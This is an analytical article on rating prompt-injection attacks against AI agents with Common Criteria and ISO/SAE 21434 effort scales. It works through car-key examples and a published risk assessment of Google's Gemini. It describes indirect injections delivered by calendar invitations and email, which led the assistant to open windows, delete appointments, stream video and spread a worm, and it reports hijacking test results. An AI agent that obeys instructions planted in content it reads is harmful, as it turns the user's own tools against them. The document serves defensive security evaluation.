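# Attack potential and attack feasibility ratings for prompt injection against AI agents

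## What is being rated, and why attacks are rated by effort

Attack potential and attack feasibility are ratings of attacks on computer systems, based on the effort an attack requires: how long it takes, how skilled the attacker must be, and what knowledge, access and equipment the attacker needs. Attack potential comes from Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying the security of IT products, and attack feasibility comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Security engineers use these ratings for products such as smart cards, operating systems and car electronics. More recently, researchers have tried them on prompt injection, an attack on AI systems that can be carried out with only a few lines of text.

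### An attack by calendar invitation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send an email, delete an appointment or run a program. Google's Gemini assistant, for example, can look up the user's appointments and, on a phone, control the lights, boiler or windows if the user has linked them to it.

Suppose a stranger sends a user a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for the user's AI assistant. When the user later asks the assistant what is on this week, it fetches the calendar entries, and the stranger's instructions arrive in the same stream of text as the user's question. The user reads the answer and types a word of thanks, and the assistant then opens the windows of the user's flat. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, did this to their own Gemini accounts. With other invitations, they got the assistant to delete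 appointments and to start a video call that streamed the user to the attacker. Google has since added defences, including extra requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions.

The weakness behind prompt injection is old. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces it to systems that don't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Current agents generally need the two combined into a single input, so an email or web page that an agent opens while working can contain text that changes its task.

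Prompt injection is the placing of instructions in an agent's input by an attacker. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, for instance a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a discount, and the victim is usually whoever runs the chatbot. In indirect injection, as in the calendar attack, the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads, and the user is the victim. The difference matters for any measure of effort because an indirect attacker needs no account on the victim's assistant and no direct interaction with it, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. For the calendar attack, that meant knowing the victim's email address and hoping that the victim's calendar wasn't set to keep out invitations from unknown senders.

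Engineers rate the attack path, the sequence of steps by which the attacker reaches the harmful outcome. Here the steps are to find the address, write the title, send the invitation and wait for the user to ask about the week. Opening the same windows by stealing the user's password would be a different path, with its own rating. A rating therefore applies to one way of making one agent do one harmful thing, rather than to the agent as a whole or to a language model in general.

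### Why engineers count effort

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break down from how often similar pumps have broken down. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) tried to apply the same approach to security. They treated a security breach as the counterpart of a mechanical failure and asked which parts of reliability theory would carry over.

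Most of the vocabulary of reliability engineering carried over well enough to security, but time did not. Reliability engineers count failures per hour of operation, or per demand for systems such as a reactor's protection system, because use puts the machine under stress. A computer system that nobody attacks can run for decades without a breach, and those decades are no evidence that it would withstand an attack. Littlewood and colleagues proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, a mixture of money, hours, experience and ability. Unlike time, effort covers work that the attacker does elsewhere, such as practising on a different copy of the system. It also covers a bribe, which takes hardly any time and whose chance of success depends on the size of the sum. In principle, one could then speak of the mean effort to the next breach, or of the probability that a system withstands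 an attack of a given effort. They presented these ideas as tentative and listed open questions.

Counting past breaches has a second problem, which is probably the bigger one for AI agents. Human attackers look for weak spots, unlike floods or worn bearings. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) describe them as deliberate and innovative adversaries who choose among many possible targets according to risk, reward and opportunity. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, add that such adversaries can observe a defender's vulnerabilities and change their plans to suit. The strongest version of this argument comes from terrorism research. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that attackers research their options before they act, so the probabilities that matter are the ones the attackers will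 act on, which may differ from the defender's even if the defender's experts are perfectly calibrated. When a critic replied that this only repackaged known limitations, Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, restated their main point that attackers often know things defenders do not, and that nobody can put a valid probability on a choice that depends on knowledge they lack.

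A test by CAISI shows the effect on a small scale. Its staff tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model with a good record against hijacking. The strongest attack from the existing test suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used in developing them. The model is old now, so neither percentage is much of a guide to current agents. The gap between them still matters, because the 11% was accurate for the existing attacks but would have been a poor forecast of the success of a serious attacker, who had no reason to use only those attacks.

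Rating effort avoids part of this problem. Littlewood and colleagues separated two questions: how breaches depend on effort, and how much effort attackers will put in over time. They addressed only the first, which concerns a property of the system. The second depends on who the attackers are and what they want, which the system's owner can rarely know. The evaluation methodology that accompanies Common Criteria (2022) discusses the attacker's motivation at some length and concludes that it is difficult to derive a probability of attack from motivation, except when the attacker is very eager or indifferent.

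Rating attacks by effort spares the engineer from guessing who will attack and when, but it still requires a decent idea of how much effort the easiest attack takes. *Intelligent Adversaries*, from the FAIR Institute, which promotes numerical analysis of cyber risk, sees no logical reason why clever adversaries should invalidate quantitative estimates but not qualitative ratings, since attackers learn and adapt in either case. That seems right, and it applies to effort ratings too. If evaluators rate a system by the easiest attack they know of, and someone finds an easier one the following month, the rating is wrong from then on.

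### The two standards

Common Criteria is meant to let buyers compare the results of independent security evaluations. Government bodies from twelve countries contributed to the current edition, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish as ISO/IEC 15408. A manufacturer submits a product, called the target of evaluation, with a statement of what the product protects and against whom. Evaluators then try to break it. Common Criteria (2022) defines attack potential as a "measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability" in the target, and the evaluators use it to decide whether a successful attack counts against the product. If the manufacturer has claimed resistance to attackers of high potential, the product fails if the evaluators find even one attack that takes only moderate potential. The introduction to the standard also cautions that unsuitable methods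 or inappropriate products can lead to meaningless results, which is relevant to AI agents because they are so unlike smart cards.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, addresses a different decision: which of the many conceivable attacks on a car matter most to its maker. Its procedure for this is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) illustrates the first steps with a car's brakes. The asset is the messages sent to the brake controller, the threat is that someone forges them, and the damage is a collision after the car brakes fully at high speed for no reason. The analyst rates the impact of that damage on road users, from negligible to severe, in terms of safety, money, operation and privacy. The analyst then looks for attack paths and gives each one an attack feasibility rating,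 from high for paths that take little effort, through medium and low, to very low for those that take the most. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard allows more than one method for rating feasibility, including the attack potential method from Common Criteria.

The last step of a TARA uses effort as a stand-in for likelihood. In a common formula that McGill and colleagues quote, security risk combines threat (how likely an attack is), vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed if tried) and consequence (how bad the result would be). In a TARA, the impact rating covers consequence, and the feasibility rating has to cover both threat and vulnerability. The reasoning is that more people can carry out an easy attack, and will find it worthwhile for smaller gains, so one should expect to see more of it. This is a sensible rule of thumb where there are many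 attackers with ordinary ambitions. It will overstate the risk from an easy attack that nobody has a reason to carry out, and understate the risk from a difficult attack on something that a government badly wants. The Common Criteria methodology allows for the second case when it notes that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the expertise and resources needed.

### Five factors

Both standards break effort down into the same five factors. In outline they are:

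- Elapsed time: how long it takes to find the weakness, develop the attack and mount it.
- Expertise: how much general skill the attacker needs in this type of product and this type of attack.
- Knowledge of the target: what the attacker must find out about this particular product, which may be public or may be a closely guarded secret.
- Window of opportunity: how much access to the target the attack needs, in time or in number of samples.
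- Equipment: what hardware, software or other tools the attacker needs, from an ordinary laptop to something a specialist has to build.

An evaluator scores each factor and adds up the points. The Common Criteria methodology notes that the factors overlap, since expertise or better equipment can often make up for a shortage of time. It also notes that skill and tools are usually linked, but not when somebody builds an attack tool that takes little expertise to use and gives it away on the Internet.

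### Why put such a rating in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a company wants to let an agent read and answer its customers' mail, its safety case has to address the fact that any outsider can write to a customer and the agent will read the message. The company is unlikely to prove that no injection will ever work. It can try to argue that the residual risk, the risk that remains once its defences are in place, is acceptable because every known attack path takes more effort than the attackers it expects would spend.

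That argument needs a measure of effort, and the existing ratings already provide one. Engineers in other industries know the scale, and a reviewer who doubts the total can check it factor by factor. Common Criteria also allows the same kind of conclusion, since a product can pass its evaluation with known weaknesses as long as exploiting them would take a stronger attacker than the manufacturer claimed the product could resist.

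The argument holds only if the factors measure something real about prompt injection, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Engineers devised them for attacks that take labour, skill and tools every time, or at least a good deal of each the first time. If an attack on a smart card needs a laboratory, a second attacker needs one too, however good the instructions. An injection is text, so anyone who has a copy can use it. Nassi and colleagues describe the effort of extending their attack to more victims as negligible, because it only involves sending the same invitation to more people. Software can also write injections and reword them when they fail, which makes it hard to say whose expertise the evaluator should score. The same injection may also work on one attempt and fail on the next, because a language model can respond differently to the same task.

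The disagreement already affects how people judge risk. According to Nassi and colleagues, many in the industry regard attacks on AI systems as low risk because they assume that such attacks take rare expertise, clusters of expensive processors and inside access to the model, which correspond to three of the five factors. Nassi and colleagues adapted the automotive method to Gemini, scored the factors themselves, and rated most of the threats they analysed as high risk or worse. Both judgements were based on effort, but they reached opposite conclusions. The open questions are what an evaluator should count as effort when anyone can copy the attack message and a program can write it, and how much weight a safety case can then put on the score.

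## How Common Criteria and ISO/SAE 21434 turn effort into a rating

Under both standards, an analyst picks a level for each of the five factors, adds up the points assigned to those levels and converts the total into a rating. The standards differ mainly in how many points they give for elapsed time and in what the rating is for.

An imaginary attack on a car shows how the arithmetic works, using points and thresholds from published tables. A manufacturer fits the doors of one model with a control unit, a small computer that unlocks the car when a command proves knowledge of a secret key. The unit stores this key, which is the same in every car of that model. An attacker buys a few used control units from scrapyards, measures how much power the chip draws while it encrypts data, and works out the key from the measurements. The attacker can then open any car of that model.

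### Points under Common Criteria

The points are in an annex to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022), the manual that evaluators follow.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
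| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (path ruled out) |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Suppose the key extraction takes three weeks, from the first idea to a working key. That scores 4 for elapsed time.

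On the expertise scale, a proficient person knows the security behavior of this type of product. An expert also knows the underlying algorithms and hardware, and the techniques for devising new attacks. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient. "Multiple experts" applies only when different steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Power measurement of this kind takes one expert, which adds 6 points.

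The score for knowledge of the target depends on how tightly the developer holds the information an attacker needs. The developer shares restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays within particular teams at the developer, and only a few named individuals have critical information. Needing the chip's confidential manual, which the chip maker gives to customers under a non-disclosure agreement, adds 3 points.

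The window of opportunity is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples, and "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred. Anything more is "difficult". The window is "unlimited" if the attacker runs no risk of detection and has no trouble getting enough samples. This attacker owns the scrapyard units and works on them at home, so the window is "unlimited" and scores 0.

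Standard equipment is readily available and includes simple attack scripts from the internet. Specialised equipment takes some effort to get. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's examples include power analysis tools, hundreds of PCs linked across the internet, and more extensive attack programs that have to be written. Bespoke equipment is specially made, very expensive, or subject to controlled distribution. The attacker's measuring kit is specialised, which adds 4 and brings the total to 4 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 4 = 17.

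The evaluator has to score the whole attack. If the measurements reveal half of the key, the evaluator must also count the effort of getting the other half, for instance by trying all the remaining possibilities. Evaluators often estimate the later steps instead of carrying them out, and record their reasons. Sometimes, though, they have to carry out the whole attack to show that it is realistic, and then score the effort it took.

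The level "none" has no points and rules out the attack path, however skilled and well equipped the attacker is. If the manufacturer gave every car its own key, the attacker would need the control unit from the victim's car for three weeks without the owner noticing, and an evaluator could reasonably decide that no such window exists. The methodology's own example is a key that changes every week when the attack on it takes two weeks.

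### From points to a pass or a fail

A total of 17 is useful only when compared with the level of vulnerability analysis that the manufacturer has claimed. Common Criteria has five such levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the claimed level sets the lowest score that a successful attack may have.

| Total points | Attack potential needed | Claims that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
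| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | none |

The key extraction scores 17, which means it needs Moderate attack potential. A control unit with that weakness can still pass at AVA_VAN.3, which requires resistance only to attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential, but it fails at AVA_VAN.4.

The names are easy to misread because an attack that requires High potential shows that the product resists attackers only up to Moderate. In the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's example, a product that claims AVA_VAN.5 fails because of a 21-point attack.

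AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both claim resistance to Basic attackers, but they differ in how hard the evaluator looks. At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses, and at AVA_VAN.2 adds an informal analysis based on general types of flaw. The search does not have to cover particular conference papers or detailed university theses at these two levels, but it does from AVA_VAN.3 upwards. At the top two levels the evaluator must also plan in advance a systematic examination of all the design evidence. A higher claim therefore raises the score an attack must reach to count as harmless, and makes the evaluator more likely to find an attack that takes little effort. The wider search matters in any field where researchers publish attacks in papers long before vulnerability bulletins list them.

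Buyers more often see a product's evaluation assurance level, or EAL, which combines a vulnerability-analysis level with other requirements, such as those for design documents and testing. EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and the top two levels, EAL6 and EAL7, include AVA_VAN.5. A product can therefore hold an EAL4 certificate even if it has a known attack rated at 14 points.

These bundles appear again in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), a 263-page list of corrections. In the annex on attack potential, it corrects cross-references and leaves the points and bands unchanged. In March 2026 the standard's users' forum, CCUF (2026), wrote to the responsible ISO committee that the forum's members were having significant trouble applying such a long list alongside the standard. CCUF also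 mentions a document on applying attack potential to deep learning, ISO/IEC 25959, so evaluators of AI products may get their own guidance on attack potential.

The 2022 methodology has the same content as ISO/IEC 18045:2022. ISO published a new edition of that standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026, so anyone starting an evaluation now should check the points against it.

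### The automotive version

ISO/SAE 21434 adapts the same method for cars. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, three consultants who assess companies against the standard, lists its points. The points for expertise, window of opportunity, equipment and knowledge of the target are the same as in Common Criteria, though the top two levels of knowledge are called "confidential" and "strictly confidential".

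ISO/SAE 21434 converts the totals into four feasibility ratings: high for 0 to 13 points, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more. The cut-offs are those of Common Criteria, with the two lowest bands merged. Feasibility ratings fall as attacks get harder, whereas Common Criteria ratings rise, so a hard attack of 22 points requires High attack potential under Common Criteria and has low feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434.

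The published tables differ in the points they assign to elapsed time. The table below compares the Common Criteria points with the automotive points that Röttgermann and colleagues print and with those that Abouelnaga and Jakobs give for EVITA, an earlier project on securing in-car networks.

| Time the attack takes | Common Criteria | ISO/SAE 21434, as Röttgermann and colleagues give it | EVITA, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs give it |
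|---|---|---|---|
| a day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a week | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a month | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| six months | 17 | 4 | 10 |
| three years | 19 | 10 | 19 |
| ten years | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The choice of column doesn't change the rating for the three-week key extraction. The other four factors add up to 13, so the total is 14 on the second column and 17 on the other two, and feasibility is medium either way. But if the same attack took five months, it would score 28 on the Common Criteria scale, 17 on the second column and 23 on the third. Under the automotive thresholds, those totals mean very low, medium and low feasibility, respectively. An analyst should take the elapsed-time row from the standard itself rather than from a paper about it. A reader who sees a feasibility rating without its points can't tell which scale was used.

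### From feasibility to risk

In a TARA, a manufacturer may determine the risk value from feasibility and impact using its own formula or a risk matrix, a grid with impact on one side and feasibility on the other. The grid below is an illustrative example.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
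| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the manufacturer rates the theft of a car's contents as a major financial loss for the owner. With medium feasibility, the key extraction gets a risk value of 3. If the same key also started the engine, that would be a second damage scenario with its own risk value.

Suppose the engineers left a test connection on the control unit switched on. Someone with ordinary skill, a laptop and the confidential manual can read the key through it in a few days. Under Common Criteria, this path scores 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 3 for knowledge. The total of 7 is Basic, so the control unit fails every claim. On the automotive points the path scores 6, feasibility is high, and the risk value rises to 4. Where several paths lead to the same harm, the most feasible one sets the rating, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain, so the 17-point attack doesn't affect the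 result until the manufacturer disables the test connection.

An analysis of the whole vehicle can overlook test connections of this sort because it assumes that attackers can't reach the vehicle's internal parts, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*. An analysis of the individual component can include them if the analyst has the hardware details. Yang and colleagues built a system that uses language models to propose and rate attack paths from such details. In four projects with car makers and suppliers, it found 11 critical paths that penetration tests then confirmed. Like a human analyst, it takes each risk value from the most feasible path. The paper also reports that human analysts make subjective assumptions and miss details of particular components, so the levels entered into these tables are judgements.

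### Two other permitted methods

ISO/SAE 21434 recommends the attack potential method as one of three. The second borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for software flaws. It uses only the part of CVSS that concerns exploitability, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs give as

E = 8.22 × C × V × P × U

Higher values in the formula mean easier attacks. C is the complexity of the attack, from 0.44 for complex attacks to 0.77 for simple ones. V, the attack vector, reflects how near the attacker has to be and is lowest, at 0.2, for attacks that need physical contact. P depends on the access rights the attacker must already have (0.27 to 0.85), and U on whether a user has to do something for the attack to work (0.62 to 0.85). The formula has no term for elapsed time, equipment or inside knowledge of the product, so these affect the result only if an analyst considers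 them when choosing C.

The third method uses the attack vector alone. The farther away the attacker can be, physically and on the network, the higher the feasibility.

Both paths to the car key need physical contact with a control unit, and neither needs access rights or help from a user. The power measurement is complex, so its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.44 × 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.52. The test connection is simple to use and scores about 0.91, which is only around a quarter of the highest value the formula can produce. The attack vector method also puts both paths at the bottom of its scale. Yet the attack potential method gave the test connection a high feasibility rating, because reading out the key takes so little time, skill and equipment. Conversely, an attack over the internet that takes a team of experts a year gets the top rating from the attack vector method and a poor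 one from the attack potential method.

The three methods can therefore give very different ratings for the same attack path. Röttgermann and colleagues don't establish how often this happens in practice. They write that they would hardly expect the three recommended methods to give the same values, but they don't test this. Their systematic comparison tests a fourth method, HEAVENS, which they often see car companies use. HEAVENS scores expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment from 0 to 3 each and leaves out elapsed time.

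HEAVENS has no factor for elapsed time, so comparing it with attack potential required an assumed value. The comparison set the points for elapsed time to half the sum of the other four factors and covered all 256 combinations of levels. In the reported results, the two methods gave the same feasibility rating in 189 cases (74%), HEAVENS gave a higher rating in 55 and a lower one in 12, and the ratings never differed by more than one level.

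That last statement doesn't fit their own tables. On attack potential, a layman with standard equipment who needs strictly confidential knowledge and difficult access scores 11 + 10, plus 10.5 for time. The total of 31.5 gives a very low rating. HEAVENS gives 3 + 3 = 6, which their conversion turns into medium, two levels away. The 74% therefore deserves some caution. Even if the count were right, it would be weak evidence, because both sides of the comparison use the same four judgements. The time points are calculated from those judgements, so none of the 256 cases can be an attack that is hard only because it takes a long time. Röttgermann and colleagues consider time a secondary factor and see dropping its separate score as an advantage. The five-month key extraction suggests otherwise, at least on the Common Criteria scale, where time alone moved it from Moderate to Beyond High.

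### What the arithmetic assumes

Adding points keeps any single factor from affecting the rating as much as it can in the CVSS formula, which multiplies. In CVSS, one low value holds down the whole result, and a requirement for physical contact keeps exploitability below 1 whatever the other values are. The largest entry in the Common Criteria table is 19, for attacks that take more than six months, so an attack needs at least two difficult factors before it counts as High. Someone who attacks a well-documented online service from an ordinary laptop, with no risk of detection, scores zero for knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment, so all the points must come from time and expertise.

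The point values are also conventions. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board says that they "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies and environments. Evaluators may also pick a number between two levels, such as one between 1 and 4 when an attack needs about twenty samples. HEAVENS uses nearly the same descriptions of the levels but assigns equal steps and equal weights.

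Adding the factors also implies that attackers can trade one for another. If the car attacker bought specially made measuring equipment and finished in a week, the score would still be 1 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 7 = 17. On the automotive points that Röttgermann and colleagues print, the same trade raises the total from 14 to 16. Real attackers do make such trades, and under the Common Criteria methodology, evaluators should use the less expensive combination when they score the exploitation of a weakness. However, the tables fix the exchange rate between time and equipment, and market prices need not match it. If a tool gets cheaper, the rating changes only when somebody scores the attack again.

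Rating an attack by its easiest path is sound as long as the paths are alternatives. But attacks often have several steps that must all succeed, and methods differ in how they rate these. EVITA rates each step from 1 (hardest) to 5 (easiest). It uses the rating of the easiest step when any one of them is enough, and that of the hardest when the attacker needs them all. In an example from Abouelnaga and Jakobs, the attacker wants to manipulate a road's speed limit. Breaking into the roadside unit rates 1 and faking traffic conditions over the radio rates 5, so the method of influencing the roadside equipment rates 5.

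Under the rule for steps that must all succeed, two steps that each take a month get the same rating as one of them alone, whereas Common Criteria counts the total time and would give 7 points instead of 4. Combining weaknesses can also lower the effort, since one may make another easier to exploit. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board warns that several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit can together justify a lower rating.

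The last assumption is that an attack path either works or doesn't. After testing, the Common Criteria evaluator compares only the successful attacks with the claim. The table has no column for how often an attack succeeds. The methodology's basic model excludes "unlikely chance occurrences", but the evaluator may cite them as a reason to depart from the calculated rating.

Evaluators can still account for chance through the existing factors. If an attack on a chip will very probably destroy it, and the attacker can obtain only one, the evaluator can set the window of opportunity to "none". Repeated guessing counts as elapsed time, as in the annex's one full calculation. A terminal accepts a number of at least four digits, with no digit repeated and no simple sequences. In the worst case the user picks only four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks for an hour after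 six wrong entries, but an attacker who makes five attempts every five minutes never triggers the lock and gets 60 guesses an hour. On average the attacker finds the right number after 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours.

The annex therefore treats guessing as an attack that a layman can complete within days, and gives it a total of 1. Its own table would add another point for the "easy" access the annex mentions, and the annex places the result below Basic even though that band starts at 0. Neither error affects the outcome, because a score this low fails every claim. The evaluator can convert chance to time because they know how many numbers are possible and how fast the terminal accepts guesses, and because each wrong guess rules out one number.

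## What published ratings of prompt injection found

In 2025, Nassi and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to rate prompt injection by effort, in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) of Google's Gemini assistants. They concluded that 73% of the threats they analysed posed a high to critical risk, and that suitable defences would reduce every threat to medium or below. They started from ISO/SAE 21434 but changed its factors, points and bands, so the same judgements about an attack give a different result on the standard's own points.

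### Fourteen threats to a Gemini user

The analysis concerns a private individual who uses Gemini to read email, keep a calendar and control home devices. The assumed attacker has no special training in attacking AI models but knows the victim's email address and can send a message, an invitation or a shared file.

Nassi and colleagues sort their 14 threats into five classes, according to how far the injected instructions reach:

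- Short-term context poisoning affects a single conversation. The assistant insults the user, advertises something or offers a phishing link.
- Long-term memory poisoning changes the information that the assistant saves about the user, so the effect lasts into later conversations. The example is disinformation.
- Tool misuse turns the tool that read the injected text against the user, as when the calendar tool deletes or adds appointments.
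- Automatic agent invocation reaches a different part of the assistant, such as the one that controls the windows, boiler and lights.
- Automatic app invocation opens other apps on an Android phone. This class covers downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of the user, stealing meeting details or emails, and a worm that sends itself to the victim's contacts.

Gemini's assistant consists of a central language model, the orchestrator, and several specialised agents for tasks such as email, calendar and home devices. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent keeps its working context to itself. This separation should have prevented a calendar entry from controlling the windows, but every agent passes its output to the orchestrator, and that output included the injected instructions. The orchestrator acted on them when the user typed the next message.

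The team filmed their attacks, but they describe no separate experiment for three of the threats: phishing, the worm and disinformation. They infer that phishing is possible from the advertising attack, which already showed the user a link the attacker chose, and that the worm is possible from the theft of emails. Their evidence for disinformation is an earlier blog post by another researcher.

For each threat, they rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy impact on a five-level scale from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four as the overall impact. A financial loss is minor below $100 and critical above $10,000. Opening the windows has a critical impact overall. They rated it severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, but critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident.

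### Six factors and an average

Six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, determine the likelihood of an attack. Higher scores mean easier attacks, which is the opposite of how points work in the two standards.

| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | laptop or smartphone | one GPU, a server or a software-defined radio | cluster of GPUs | tools that only threat actors own, such as high-end spyware |
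| Expertise | layman | computing graduate | PhD-level skill in AI | group of data scientists |
| Window of opportunity | any time | often, such as at certain hours | about once a month | about once a year |
| Knowledge | none, or public | user's email address | user's password | how the assistant is built |
| Elapsed time | under a day | under a week | under a month | under a year |
| User interaction | none | something users do often | something users do rarely | heavy involvement, such as typing in details |

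The added factor, user interaction, suits indirect injection because the attacker has to wait until the victim's assistant opens the poisoned content. The knowledge factor also has a different meaning in the standards, where it measures how tightly the developer guards information about the product. Here, two of its four levels concern information about the victim.

Nassi and colleagues average the six scores and divide the range from 0 to 3 into five equal bands, with boundaries at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The scores are whole numbers, so totals out of 18 are easier to work with, and the grid below shows their risk matrix with the bands converted to totals.

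| Likelihood (total) | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (15–18) | low | medium | high | very high | critical |
| Likely (11–14) | low | medium | high | high | very high |
| Moderately likely (8–10) | very low | low | medium | high | high |
| Unlikely (4–7) | very low | very low | low | medium | medium |
| Very unlikely (0–3) | very low | very low | very low | low | low |

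Thirteen of the 14 threats received the same likelihood rating. The attacker needs a laptop (scored 3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), the victim's email address (2) and less than a day of preparation (3), and can attack at any time (3). The victim has to ask an everyday question (2). The six scores total 15 and average 2.5, which is rated "very likely". Phishing is rated "likely" because the victim must also type in personal details, which lowers the victim's score to 0, the total to 13 and the average to 2.17.

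| Impact | Threats | Risk | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | opening windows, streaming video, stealing emails, worm | critical | medium |
| Critical | phishing | very high | medium |
| Severe | stealing meeting details | very high | medium |
| Moderate | abusive messages, boiler, lights, locating the user | high | low |
| Minor | advertising, changing appointments, downloading a file | medium | very low |
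| Negligible | disinformation | low | very low |

Ten of the 14 threats (71%) are rated high or above, not 73% as the paper reports. The paper probably counted streaming video twice, because its summary table has separate rows for attacks by invitation and by email. That would give 11 out of 15, or 73%. The paper also rates disinformation, at the bottom of the list, inconsistently. The text gives it a minor safety impact, which would make it a medium risk under the matrix, but the summary table lists the impact as negligible. Neither error changes the overall results much.

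The threats have nearly the same likelihood scores, so apart from phishing, every difference in risk comes from the impact rating. This is partly reasonable, because the attacks are delivered the same way and differ mainly in what the injected text asks for, but some are harder than others. Opening other apps works only on Android, and stealing the meeting details took two invitations, while most of the other attacks took one. Delivery also depends on the victim's calendar settings, although a colleague or former partner may get past the stricter ones. Nassi and colleagues discuss this and assume that most people keep the default setting, so these settings don't affect the score.

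### One point from a different answer

The typical attack has the lowest total that still counts as "very likely". Under the study's definitions, an injection scores 1 for user interaction if it waits for the user to ask about recently shared documents, which people do less often than they check their email. Its total is then 14, which makes it "likely", and a critical impact gives a very high risk instead of a critical one.

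The defended assistant is just as close to a boundary. Nassi and colleagues consider a combination of five defences:

- keeping each agent's context separate
- checking inputs and outputs with fixed rules
- comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside content
- asking the user to confirm actions that involve outside content
- limiting how many tools or agents one request can set off

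They reason that an attacker would need significant AI expertise (1), a cluster of GPUs (1), detailed knowledge of how the defences work (0) and several months (0) to get past all of these. The scores for window of opportunity and user interaction stay at 3 and 2. The total is 7 and the average is 1.17, just below the boundary of 1.2, so the attack is rated "unlikely".

If any one of those judgements overstates what the attack requires by one step, the total is 8 and the attack is "moderately likely". This would be the case if, for instance, a single GPU could do the cluster's job or preparation took three weeks. The risk would then rise from medium to high for the theft of meeting details and for the four critical-impact threats other than phishing. Phishing would stay at medium if it kept its lower score for user interaction.

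Errors of one step in both ratings would change the conclusion further. The defences are reported to lower the likelihood by three bands, from very likely to unlikely, but with totals of 14 and 8 they would lower it by only one, from likely to moderately likely. The matrix gives a high risk for a severe impact in both of those bands, so the defences would appear not to reduce the risk of meeting details being stolen.

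Nassi and colleagues gave the defended design a score of 7 without building an assistant with the five defences and trying to break it. The cluster, the expertise, the inside knowledge and the months of work are therefore all estimates, though they may be good ones. The score of 15 is for attacks that mostly worked on a real product, but the paper presents the two scores side by side as if the evidence for them were similar.

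### The same two cases on the standards' points

The table below gives Common Criteria points for the typical attack and the attack on the defended assistant, following the study's own levels as closely as possible. "Several months" counts as three months, and a GPU cluster counts as specialised equipment because the Common Criteria Maintenance Board puts hundreds of linked PCs at that level.

| Factor | Undefended assistant | Defended assistant |
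|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a day: 0 | three months: 10 |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | restricted: 3 | critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 6 | 31 |

The typical attack is rated much the same as before. Its 6 points put it in the Basic band, so the assistant would fail every Common Criteria claim, and they also mean high feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434. Strictly, an email address isn't restricted information about the product and should score 0, but that would lower the total to 3, which is in the same band.

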